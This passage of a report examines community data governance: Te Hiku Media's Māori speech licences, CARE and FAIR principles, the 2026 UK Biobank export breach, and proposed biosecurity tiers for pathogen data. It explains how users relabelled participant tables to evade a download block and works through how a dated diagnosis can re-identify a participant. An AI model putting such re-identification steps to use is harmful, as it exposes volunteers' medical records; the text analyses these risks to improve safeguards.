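The new version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence. The specialists were willing to release a model with that fault because either word could be grammatical, but they refused to release one that failed on the speech of the five iwi who own the station. The word error rate can't reflect this difference because it counts every wrong word equally.

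The team suspected that 930 hours of added English audio had taught the model to link the sound *h* too strongly with the letter. They added about 90 hours of recordings with many regional accents and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the problem well enough for release, and the error rate fell again. Because they added both kinds of data together, their account doesn't show which helped. It is also Te Hiku's own account of its methods, and there was no comparison team working without the specialists. Still, an engineer who didn't know the dialect would have had little reason to hold back a model with a better score.

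### Why small languages fare badly on the web

Developers who scrape a small language from the web often can't tell what they have collected. In *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Julia Kreutzer and colleagues had volunteers check samples from 205 single-language collections in five large web datasets. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. Some were labeled as the wrong language. Even volunteers who didn't speak a language well could spot many of the faults, so a small community could do much of this checking without a large team of experts.

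Machine translation makes the problem worse. Brian Thompson and colleagues found in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) that websites often publish the same text in many languages, and that the poor quality of these versions suggests that software translated them. Such text makes up a large fraction of everything online in small languages, while original writing outweighs it in widely spoken ones. A model trained on this text learns the translation software's mistakes, and people may then publish the model's own output on the web, where later crawlers collect it.

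Te Hiku's language specialists transcribe or review each recording and confirm that it is suitable before it enters a training set. They can remove offensive material, as well as knowledge that custom reserves for particular people, which no general quality filter would recognise. They can also choose recordings to suit the purpose, for example by using only native speakers for a tool that learners will imitate. This takes far more time than scraping.

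OpenAI took the other approach with Whisper, a speech recognition model it released in September 2022. It trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, of which 1,381 hours were in te reo, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). That is only 0.2 per cent of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku's competition produced. Some of the te reo hours could be mislabelled, though. OpenAI acknowledges in its paper on Whisper that most of the model's supposed Welsh translation data was English audio that software had labelled as Welsh.

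*OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that a single model for so many languages is ground-breaking. Its main questions, which Willison (2023) quotes on his blog, are where OpenAI got its Indigenous data and who gave it the right to build on that data and release the result. According to a summary by the website Best of AI, Te Hiku trained Whisper further on te reo and New Zealand English, cut its error rate significantly, and still said it would not use such a model in production. If so, Te Hiku's objection doesn't depend on Whisper being inaccurate.

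Te Hiku's 92 per cent figure doesn't show how far ahead of general models its model is. A fair comparison would require testing both on the same recordings, including speakers with the Far North accent, and using the newest general models as well as Whisper. Jones told the NZ Herald (2024) that tools from Google and OpenAI still lagged in te reo pronunciation, and that no proficient speakers were involved in making them.

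### The Kaitiakitanga licence, clause by clause

Te Hiku sets its own terms in the Kaitiakitanga licence, and several tools each have a separate version. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and a *kaitiaki* is a guardian.

Te Hiku describes itself as the caretaker of the recordings rather than their owner, with duties to the people who made them and to their families. It applies the same principle to its transcription service. Under the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, people who upload audio remain the guardians of that audio and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve its models. The pronunciation app Rongo analyses speech on the user's phone and sends nothing to Te Hiku unless the user chooses to share it. If a user does share a recording, however, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of both the recording and the app's scores for it.

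Te Hiku Media grants permission according to how its data will be used, whereas a standard open licence permits any use in advance. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists the uses prohibited by the licence for Te Hiku's programming interface, Papa Reo: surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech, and anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty principles. Each customer must sign a legally binding agreement to follow these terms. The ban on building collections also bars competitors from using Te Hiku's transcripts to train rival models.

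Any benefit from the data must go back to the source of the data, and Te Hiku reinvests it in reviving the language. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* gives no formula for how much to return, so a company would have to negotiate what it owed.

Te Hiku justifies these limits in its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which explains that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods such as open data, so opening everything would mainly help others. Open Future's founders make a similar point about the "paradox of open". Te Hiku relies on open-source software from Mozilla and NVIDIA. This is consistent with its argument, which concerns who can profit from open resources and doesn't require anyone to avoid them.

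Te Hiku also calls its data licence a "living license" that it will change as it sees fit. That lets it respond to uses, such as voice cloning, that nobody foresaw when people made the recordings. But a company may hesitate to build a product on terms that Te Hiku can revise, especially when they depend on Te Hiku's interpretation of *tikanga*, or Māori custom. By 2022 no outside organisation had used the data licence, according to the Pulitzer Center, though Te Hiku already offered most of its tools through the Papa Reo interface.

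### CARE and FAIR

The licence applies a wider idea, *Indigenous data sovereignty*. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026), in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, trace the term to cloud computing, where "data sovereignty" meant that data came under the law of the country where it was stored. Indigenous scholars redefined it around the people the data comes from, so that an Indigenous nation's laws and customs would govern its data wherever it was stored. Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports this view by recognising their right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions.

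Open science has a different set of principles, called FAIR, which date from 2016. Under these principles, researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. FAIR data need not be open to everyone, because "accessible" data can still require a password or have conditions on access. But the principles don't address who gains or loses from the data's use. A collection of elders' voices could have a catalogue number, a standard file format and a clear licence, and still be used to build a surveillance tool.

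In 2018 a workshop in Botswana, with Indigenous delegates from several continents, produced the CARE principles to fill that gap. Maui Hudson was one of their authors. For a speech dataset they would require roughly the following:

- *Collective benefit*: the speakers' community gains something from the data, such as a transcription tool or paid work.
- *Authority to control*: the community decides who may use the recordings, and for what.
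- *Responsibility*: users of the data explain how they use it and help the community to build its own skills.
- *Ethics*: the community's own values determine what counts as harm, and its future generations count as well.

A holder can follow both sets of principles by publishing a full description of a dataset and the procedure for requesting it, while withholding the files. The two sets conflict over reuse, because FAIR encourages people to find new purposes for old data, while a community with authority to control its data may want to approve each new purpose.

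Neither set is law, so some communities attach digital labels to their material in other people's archives, stating where it came from and how they expect others to treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a tribe in north-eastern North America, have labelled wax cylinder recordings from 1890 held in the Library of Congress. Kukutai notes that the labels aren't legally enforceable, but they give careful researchers information about provenance that a scraped copy usually lacks.

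### Other communities, other terms

Te Hiku had advantages that most small language communities lack. Māori make up about 17 per cent of New Zealand's population, and te reo's alphabet and word structure are close enough to English for existing software to handle. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) reports that Te Hiku had also raised $15 million by 2022. Its work has helped related languages. Using te reo data as a base, a Cook Islands researcher needed only tens of hours of recordings to train a model with roughly 70 per cent accuracy. The Pulitzer Center also describes the Makah of the Pacific Northwest, whose language has only about a dozen speakers left and can express a whole English sentence in a single word.

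Some newer projects have very few resources. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Community members translate English sentences and record speech, elders review the results, and the community decides what happens to the data. *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) reports that a team under the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan made a synthetic Māori voice from less than eight hours of recordings. Keegan wants the community, not his university, to be the voice's guardian. But the team relies on a Wellington company that donated hosting and computing power for one year, so the project will need other funding after that.

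Mozilla's Common Voice collection let people download volunteers' recordings for any purpose. In 2021, Mozilla began exploring a licence closer to Te Hiku's. Its newer platform, the Mozilla Data Collective, lets dataset providers choose the terms of use. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) includes the platform among the community-led alternatives to scraping. Communities can use it to distribute data without building their own platform, but they have to trust Mozilla to run it.

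African researchers have tried to set different terms for users in rich and poor countries. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, developed by legal researchers in South Africa and Kenya, gives people in developing countries easier access than people in wealthy ones, who are expected to return some benefit to the community. The Esethu licence, which covers a dataset of isiXhosa speech from South Africa, has a similar aim. These terms are more open than Te Hiku's and better suited to languages with many small local companies that need data. They also require the licence holder to verify where users come from, which is difficult once copies circulate.

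### Whom the licence binds

An agreement binds only the people who sign it. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy rights, so Kukutai concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence against misuse. In the United States, federally recognised tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them. In *Indigenous groups in New Zealand and US take issue with some AI* (Business Day, 2023), Michael Running Wolf, a technologist working on Native American languages, says that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for data or to share what they collect.

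Te Hiku's stronger protection is technical. Customers send audio to its interface and get text back, so they never receive the training recordings. This resembles controlled access more than an ordinary data licence, and Te Hiku can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. It can't cut off access to te reo that other people have put on the web. In a discussion titled *Māori language governance & removal*, a Hugging Face user proposed that OpenAI retrain Whisper without te reo. As with LAION's images, a new version would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

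Other Māori organisations are working on storage and public policy. In 2026 they launched Te Pā Tūwatawata, a Māori-owned storage network. Kirikowhai Mikaere, one of the people behind it, told RNZ (2026) that without such storage, AI models trained on Indigenous knowledge remain exposed to foreign law and corporate interests. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that works on data for iwi leaders, has also published a framework for Māori data in AI and urged government agencies to adopt it (RNZ, *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, 2025), but neither the framework nor the storage network stops foreign companies from scraping public websites.

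### Who speaks for te reo

Te Hiku answers to five iwi, but people all over New Zealand speak te reo. The Māori technologist Karaitiana Taiuru objects to treating Māori as one group with one set of data rights. In *Kaitiakitanga Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) points out that no single body represents all Māori, that each iwi is independent, and that most don't elect their representatives. He adapted Te Hiku's licence into separate versions for iwi, *hapū* (clans), extended families and other groups. These versions let anyone use and share the data for free, as long as the licence stays attached and nobody sells the data or uses it commercially. A researcher Te Hiku would turn away might therefore be free to use another group's recordings.

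In an earlier post, *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru goes further, arguing that no person or iwi owns te reo, that public money has paid for much of its revival, and that it will survive only if everyone uses it everywhere. He praises Te Hiku's work but says it had a conflict of interest when it accused the translation company Lionbridge of digital colonisation, because both organisations wanted to digitise the language. Te Hiku does have a conflict, since the ban on building Māori datasets with its tools protects its market position as well as its community. But Te Hiku's elders and tribal trustees can hold it to account in ways they can't with Lionbridge.

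The disagreement also occurs within iwi. Tikanga in Technology, a research programme at the University of Waikato, worked with Ngāti Tiipa, one of 33 iwi and hapū in the Waikato confederation, and found that frameworks written for iwi or for all Māori can overlook hapū. Ostrom's idea of nested layers would suit hapū better than a single Māori authority, because each hapū would decide about its own recordings. A dataset of the whole language would then need permission from a great many groups.

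### The cost of staying out

Speakers are also disadvantaged if their language is missing from the products everybody uses. Kevin Scannell, who works on technology for Irish, told the Pulitzer Center that a website that reads text aloud is useful, but isn't the same as having the language on everyone's phone. Running Wolf fears that speakers of languages without such tools will be shut out of the digital economy. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* acknowledges that communities that withhold knowledge for fear of exploitation may end up keeping it from their own people.

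Many Māori are already engaging with AI. At New Zealand's national performing arts festival in 2025, the group Angitū performed a haka about the benefits and dangers of AI. Sapignoli and Hudson report that the performers composed part of it with ChatGPT and then refined it themselves.

Jones accepts that Te Hiku will eventually have to work with large technology companies if te reo is to reach most phones. But Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that Te Hiku has turned down companies' offers and believes Māori should decide whether Apple's assistant Siri speaks Māori. Jones responded in Scoop to the argument that a flawed tool is better than none, saying that harming a language can be worse than doing nothing and that developers should test their tools against Māori standards. This fear is reasonable because many people learn te reo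 as adults, and they may copy an assistant's bad pronunciation that a fluent speaker could ignore.

Keegan thinks a generative model built entirely by and for Māori would cost too much. As a compromise, he has proposed giving existing models controlled access to collections that Māori keep in their own repositories. If a model retrieves material from a collection only to answer questions, and is never trained on it, its guardians can later withdraw the collection.

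## UK Biobank: controlled access and the 2026 breach

Keegan's compromise for Māori collections depends on letting people use data without exporting it. UK Biobank, a British medical charity, has been moving towards this kind of access since 2020. It holds health records, genome sequences and survey answers from 500,000 volunteers, and approved researchers anywhere in the world may study them. In April 2026 it learned that people had exported participants' records and were offering them for sale on a Chinese website.

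The volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010, when they were 40 to 69 years old. Each visited an assessment centre, answered questions about health and lifestyle, gave biological samples, and agreed to let UK Biobank follow their medical records. According to *Introduction to UK Biobank*, 94.5 per cent are white and participants are less deprived than the average Briton, so they aren't a cross-section of the country. But few other collections hold so many kinds of information about so many people. When the full genome data came out, more than 30,000 researchers from over 90 countries had registered to use UK Biobank, according to UKRI's *World’s largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*.

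AI developers value the collection because it links measurements taken years ago to later illnesses. Delphi-2M, a model published in 2025, was trained on the medical histories of about 400,000 participants to estimate a person's future risk of more than 1,000 diseases. In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026), a maker of DNA sequencers, announced a project to build an immune-system dataset for AI from 80,000 participants' blood samples. The government-backed programme Sovereign AI is contributing £1.57 million (EconoTimes, *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study*, 2026). The company that profiles the samples will return the data to UK Biobank for others to use. UK Biobank asks every project to return its results. Unlike Common Crawl, it therefore ties use to contribution, as Ostrom's second principle recommends.

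### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012 and let them download data for approved projects. Each university or company signed a Material Transfer Agreement, promising to keep the data secure and delete it when the project ended, usually after three years. At first each project received only the data needed to test a particular hypothesis. From 2016, as genetic data became available, UK Biobank also released broader datasets for exploratory work. By mid-2024 more than 4,000 projects had downloaded participants' records.

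The genome data ran to petabytes, and storing a copy would have cost a research group millions of pounds a year. So in 2020 UK Biobank began building the Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service that stores the data and lets researchers analyse it there. It opened to all approved researchers in 2021. Whole genomes never left the platform, but researchers could still download almost everything else until mid-2024, when UK Biobank adopted a policy of "platform by default" and granted only limited exceptions.

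To enforce the policy, UK Biobank marked every file it supplied as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed their results to publish. The block depended on a file's label, not its contents, so a user could open a table of participants, alter it, save it as a new file and download it as if it were a result. The contract and the compulsory training forbade this, but the platform did not prevent it.

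### The Five Safes and the missing check

UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes, a framework for confidential research data that grew out of work at Britain's Office for National Statistics in 2003. The answers to the framework's five questions are meant to be judged together, so that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. In describing how it met them, UK Biobank interprets the questions differently from usual, especially the last two.

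| Element | Usual meaning | UK Biobank's version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data | The holder treats the data to protect confidentiality | Researchers receive de-identified data |
| Safe projects | The holder approves each project and its public benefit | Only approved health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Researchers have training and authorisation | UK Biobank vets all researchers |
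| Safe settings | A secure environment prevents unauthorised use | A contract sets strict security requirements |
| Safe outputs | Somebody screens results before release | UK Biobank reviews researchers' publications |

medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* draws attention to the discrepancy. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, is right that it matters. A contract doesn't prevent misuse in the way that a locked environment can, and a review of published papers comes long after the data has left.

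In a trusted research environment, a person or a program examines each file before a researcher can move it from the platform to their own computer. This *output check*, which UK Biobank also calls an airlock, blocks any file that contains records of individual participants. The checker also looks for results about very small groups, since a table showing one case of a rare disease in one district may reveal who has it. In its guidance for publications, UK Biobank already tells researchers to suppress very small numbers and round the rest. The European Health Data Space will also depend on secure platforms, and biosecurity researchers have proposed them for pathogen data.

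Checking is slow because legitimate results can look like raw data. A genetic study may produce a table with millions of rows, one per DNA variant, and a checker must distinguish this from a table with one row per person. Nearly 5,000 researchers used the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. UK Biobank planned to have an AI system sort the files instead.

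UK Biobank had recognised the gap before the breach. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government not to put patients' GP records on the platform until output checks were in place. The government approved researchers' use of those records in February 2026, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026). But UK Biobank did not apply the same condition to the coded diagnoses already on the platform. In March 2026, medConfidential wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking".

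### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Alibaba Group. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. The board created an Oversight Committee to investigate, and the committee's report sets out what UK Biobank learned (UK Biobank, 2026).

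The first listing advertised records of all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer and obtained screenshots. Because each project uses different identification numbers for participants, the staff could trace the screenshots to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher reported that a postgraduate who was not registered on it had logged in with a colleague's credentials, exported the data and offered it for sale. Another listing led to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had done much the same through a registered researcher's account.

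In the remaining case, a screenshot in the listing showed identification numbers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital. Chao-Yang's lead researcher contacted the seller and found that the dataset on offer was not the hospital's. UK Biobank examined a copy and matched it to another project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank still doesn't know how Chao-Yang's numbers got into the listing. The Committee believes that people altered data on the platform and exported it in all three cases, but named hospitals have given accounts of who did it and how for only two.

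Even those accounts come from the hospitals themselves, and UK Biobank cannot verify them independently. It has obtained the platform's logs back to mid-2024, though they may be incomplete. Another anonymous report, on 25 April, concerned a Chinese training company called MUMDATA. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University. The informant also supplied a sample dataset, which UK Biobank could not link to any particular project.

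Alibaba removed the listings and set up automatic searches for new ones. The technology minister, Ian Murray, told MPs that the vendor did not believe anyone had bought data from the three listings (Murray, 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). This is hard to confirm because Xianyu doesn't transfer files. Sellers deliver them by other means, such as a cloud drive, so a buyer and seller who met on Xianyu could have completed the deal elsewhere. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of participants' records from one seller.

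UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed all of this. The outside risk expert who advised the Committee thought UK Biobank might never have known without the tip-off.

### Would vetting by country have stopped it?

All the hospitals were Chinese, so Parliament soon turned to who should have access. The Conservative spokesman, Lincoln Jopp, asked for government agencies to help secure UK Biobank's systems, including by vetting the institutions it trusts (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026). UK Biobank already vetted institutions, requiring each to have a record of legitimate health research and to be in a country not under British, American or EU sanctions. It had also discussed some categories of applicant with government security advisers.

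The hospitals passed these tests. Stricter checks on their registered researchers would probably not have helped either, because the two people the hospitals identified had never registered. They had borrowed accounts from registered colleagues.

A ban on all Chinese institutions, like the American rules that bar named countries from some US health data, would have prevented these exports. But every other user could still have relabelled a data table as a research result and downloaded it, and users outside China have been careless too. UK Biobank suspended a major American university because one of its researchers had not looked after the data properly, and medConfidential notes that UK Biobank's chief executive named Yale to the BBC as an example of its action against misuse. The three listings are also poor evidence that Chinese institutions are riskier than others, because UK Biobank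 found them by searching a single Chinese marketplace after a tip-off.

A ban would also have had drawbacks. Participants had agreed to let UK Biobank share their data on equal terms with British and foreign researchers, and in 2019 UK Biobank had held a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to use the data. Both anonymous informants were presumably in China.

Tighter logins address the failure more directly. Before reopening, UK Biobank is making two-factor authentication mandatory and logging users out after 15 minutes of inactivity, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. This should stop people from using an account without its owner's knowledge, but an owner willing to lend a password can also share a security code. An output check would have applied to both the postgraduate and the registered colleague, because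 it doesn't depend on knowing who is using the account.

### How a dated diagnosis can identify someone

Researchers never receive participants' names, addresses, exact dates of birth or NHS numbers. UK Biobank also withholds rare occupations and the names of hospitals, blurs faces in brain scans, and normally gives a home's location only to the nearest square kilometre or a similarly broad area. But each participant still has their own row in the data, and someone who knows a few ordinary facts about a participant may be able to find that row.

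An attacker might have a table that shows each participant's month and year of birth, sex and recruitment centre. Ages 40 to 69 cover 30 years, or 360 birth months. With two sexes and 22 centres, there are 360 × 2 × 22 = 15,840 combinations. If the 500,000 participants were spread evenly, each combination would contain 500,000 / 15,840, or about 32 people. An attacker who knew these facts about a neighbour would have about 32 rows to choose from.

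Suppose the attacker also knows the day on which the neighbour received a diagnosis that 1 in 100 participants received at some point over ten years. The chance that a given one of the other 31 people received the same diagnosis on the same day is 1/100 × 1/3,650, or 1 in 365,000. The chance that at least one of the 31 did is about 1 in 12,000, or about 1 in 390 if the attacker knows only the month. A single matching row is therefore almost certainly the neighbour's, and it may contain all of the neighbour's other diagnoses and survey answers in the dataset.

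Knowing about a common illness with a vague date helps an attacker much less. If one in five participants had the condition and the attacker knew only the year, the chance that none of the other 31 matched would be (1 − 0.02)³¹, or about 53 per cent.

The real groups are uneven, as women make up 54 per cent of participants and 43 per cent of all participants were in their sixties when they joined. Adjusting for these figures alone gives about 25 men under 60 and about 44 women over 60 for each birth month and centre. The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows the neighbour took part. Otherwise, the matching row might belong to a stranger with the same birth month and diagnosis. An error in a recorded date would prevent the match. The Committee has not published a full list of the fields in the exported tables, so it is unclear how easily someone could identify a neighbour this way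 from the data on Xianyu.

The Guardian had already shown that such a match was possible. In March 2026 it reported that researchers had accidentally published participants' records along with their computer code, and it found a willing participant in UK Biobank's data using details she had provided. The chief executive replied in Collins (2026), *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, that this was not a failure of confidentiality because she had supplied the details herself. But a relative or an employer might already know the same details.

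UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years of a participant being identified against their will, which the Committee expresses as a rate below 1 in 500,000. That figure counts only known cases, and people who identify someone for blackmail or gossip have little reason to tell UK Biobank. The figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that a determined attacker would succeed.

The Committee acknowledges that research on the risk lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour". It wants UK Biobank to commission outside research with other health databases, covering rare diseases, remote postcodes, participants' social media habits, and recent AI models such as Anthropic's Claude and Mythos. A better model could make the outside facts much easier to collect, though it would not change the arithmetic above. A person needs perhaps an hour to search one neighbour's posts for the date of an operation.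 An AI agent could repeat the search for thousands of people, but nobody yet knows how many matches that would produce.

### Closure and slow reopening

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April at the government's request and stopped all running analyses. It told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen the platform in early May. The Committee's report, which the board endorsed on 1 June, made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank could not carry them out and still reopen on that timetable.

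The most important recommendation for this breach is that no participant's record should leave the platform, enforced first by manual output checks and later by automated ones. The Committee also called for an outside security review, a dedicated security team, a review of how UK Biobank approves and monitors researchers, and audits to confirm that old downloads have been deleted. In future, staff must tell a standing committee of the board about an incident within 24 hours, whereas in April the full board waited a week to be told. UK Biobank must also be able to contact every participant on the same day, because many learned of the breach from the news. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

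Collins (2026) announced in *UKB-RAP* a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would be able to analyse data but not download results. Manual checks with limited capacity would follow later in 2026, and automated checks by early 2027. The early 2027 date may be optimistic, because in a more detailed timetable in the Committee's report, developers finish the AI component between April and June 2027.

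The platform was still closed at the end of September. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for reopening: outside experts must find the platform secure, the public bodies that supply health records must approve, and each project and institution must have completed its training, annual reports and deletions. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security firm had confirmed the platform met its security requirements. On 13 November Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and health data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites users to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening", which suggests that access is returning but doesn't confirm that anyone has it yet.

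UK Biobank reported the breach to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 17 April and answered its questions by 5 May. On 29 April, the ICO's criminal investigators contacted UK Biobank about whether a third party had committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers people who obtain or disclose personal data without the controller's consent. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September. Neither inquiry appears to have produced a public finding by early December.

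The breach has influenced policy more quickly. The government published guidance based on the Five Safes, *Safeguarding UK Human Genomic Data*, alongside the Committee's report, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

### Who investigated, and what "de-identified" means

medConfidential calls the Committee's review "neither comprehensive nor forensic". Its chair, Bernard Taylor, also chairs UK Biobank's audit and risk committee. Another member chairs the committee that oversees access. UK Biobank's general counsel acted as secretary and was also one of the seven executives whom the Committee interviewed. It saw all seven, and two participants, on a single day, and interviewed no other staff.

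These weaknesses are serious because the Committee had to judge whether UK Biobank's managers had ignored a known risk. medConfidential also complains, mostly fairly, that the review excluded more than 500 other cases in which participants' data reached the internet. The Committee did discuss data left in public code repositories, and blamed the large number of downloaded copies, but it did not count the cases or investigate them individually. It was still candid about several failures, and medConfidential bases some of its strongest criticism on the Committee's figures.

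The dispute over "de-identified" is partly about law. medConfidential argues that the exported records were always personal data, and points out that section 170 would not apply if they weren't. UK Biobank acknowledges on its website that the ICO calls such records "pseudonymised". British law treats pseudonymised records as personal data at least when the organisation holding them can link them back to people, as UK Biobank can. "De-identified" correctly describes what UK Biobank removed, but a volunteer could easily take it to mean that nobody can trace the record.

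Many researchers accepted that the platform had to close, but they told UK Biobank about missed thesis deadlines, lost conference submissions and grants that kept running while they could do no work. UK Biobank has extended projects and computing credits by six months, but that may not help a student much if their funding ends in the meantime. It also stopped accepting applications for new projects, and its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next data release in the first half of 2027.

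The restrictions will also be harder on some fields than others. When UK Biobank made its platform the default way to access data in 2024, imaging researchers objected that it lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank let some of them keep downloading data. It no longer accepts requests for new exemptions. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, still supports the change because the old system's weakness was its reliance on trust. As a quicker remedy, medConfidential proposes moving the data and its users to secure platforms that NHS England and Genomics England already run.

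### What an output check cannot reach

The Committee expects that a repeat of the April incident "should no longer be possible" once checks are in place. This is reasonable for bulk exports from the platform, if the checks work as intended. But someone may be able to sell participants' records without using the platform, since about 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before the 2024 change.

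About 700 institutions have failed to confirm that they deleted their copies. Around 200 have exemptions that let them keep data, in most cases until the end of 2026. About 1,200 older projects still held downloads in April, and the last of these projects must finish by April 2027. UK Biobank has a contractual right to audit deletions, but even an audit can't prove that nobody kept a copy on a private disk. It also requires researchers to delete their copies before they can return to the platform, which gives active researchers a strong reason to comply but has little effect on groups that have finished their work.

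The output checks can miss participants' data in AI models. A researcher who trains a model on the platform may want to take its parameters away, and the Committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce participants' records. A checker looking for rows of participants' data would find none in a file of parameters. Researchers can test for memorisation, as they can with models trained on the Common Pile, but a model that passes may still repeat a record when prompted differently. UK Biobank could require these models to stay on the platform. That would protect participants better, but a hospital wanting to use one to predict its patients' illnesses would have to send their records to the platform or do without the model.

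## Pathogen data: restricting access for biosecurity, sharing it for public health

UK Biobank restricts access to protect the volunteers whose records it holds. Data about dangerous viruses raises a different problem because it could harm people who have no connection with it. When a new disease appears, health agencies and vaccine makers need such data within days, but an AI model trained on it might help someone make a virus more dangerous. Biosecurity researchers, who work to prevent the deliberate spread of disease, therefore want to know who downloads the riskiest data. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) are negotiating how quickly countries must share data on new pathogens and what they should get in return.

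### Models that never saw viral data

The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which generates DNA, have already tried leaving viral data out of training. Both models work much like language models but learn from biological sequences instead of text. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report that the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. They regard this as early evidence that a model needs data on human viruses to become good at working with them.

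The evidence doesn't show that the missing data would have let anyone make a pathogen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), found no published case in which an AI system designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. AI has so far helped people more with computer tasks than with laboratory work, where practical skill is still a large barrier. In one trial, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve 153 novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Models have improved a great deal since, so that result is less reassuring now.

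Leaving data out of an open-weight model's training is also not a permanent safeguard. If the data stays public, other people can train the model on it and restore some of the missing ability.

An experiment with ordinary text gave a more hopeful result. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, from groups including EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on an unfiltered collection of text and others on versions without text related to biological threats. To filter billions of words, the team first used a list of terms to find documents that might be relevant, then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

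Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats, as measured by test questions, without lowering their scores on tests of general ability. When the team then trained the filtered models on the missing material, they resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood, which were designed to suppress knowledge a model already had.

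The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it along with a question, for example through a search tool. Many current models search the web, so filtering protects less well against their misuse. The experiment also doesn't show whether the method works for much larger models. Little can be concluded from it about models such as Evo 2, because the filter looks for passages about biological threats, and DNA files don't contain such passages.

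### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed sorting biological data into five tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond. A dataset's tier depends on how much training on it would probably add to a model's most dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data would be in BDL-0, with no restrictions. Each higher tier has a stricter access rule and keeps most of the safeguards of the tier below.

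| Tier | Access rule | Examples of safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Managed access | Logs of who took what, limits on download volume, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Approval of the intended use | Secure research platform, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Screening beforehand | Provenance records on the platform, facial recognition |

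A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies which user's copy leaked. A decoy is a realistic false record that no legitimate project should need, so opening it attracts attention. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tools are immature. Watermarks may not survive editing, and a thief might plant another user's watermark. Alerts for unusual behaviour need a record of normal behaviour, which mostly doesn't exist yet.

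The upper tiers rely on trusted research environments, the kind of platform that UK Biobank users exported participants' records from. The proposal includes the output check that UK Biobank lacked, and the check would also cover dangerous biological content. Researchers would also be barred from exporting the parameters of a model trained on high-hazard data, which UK Biobank's planned checks don't cover.

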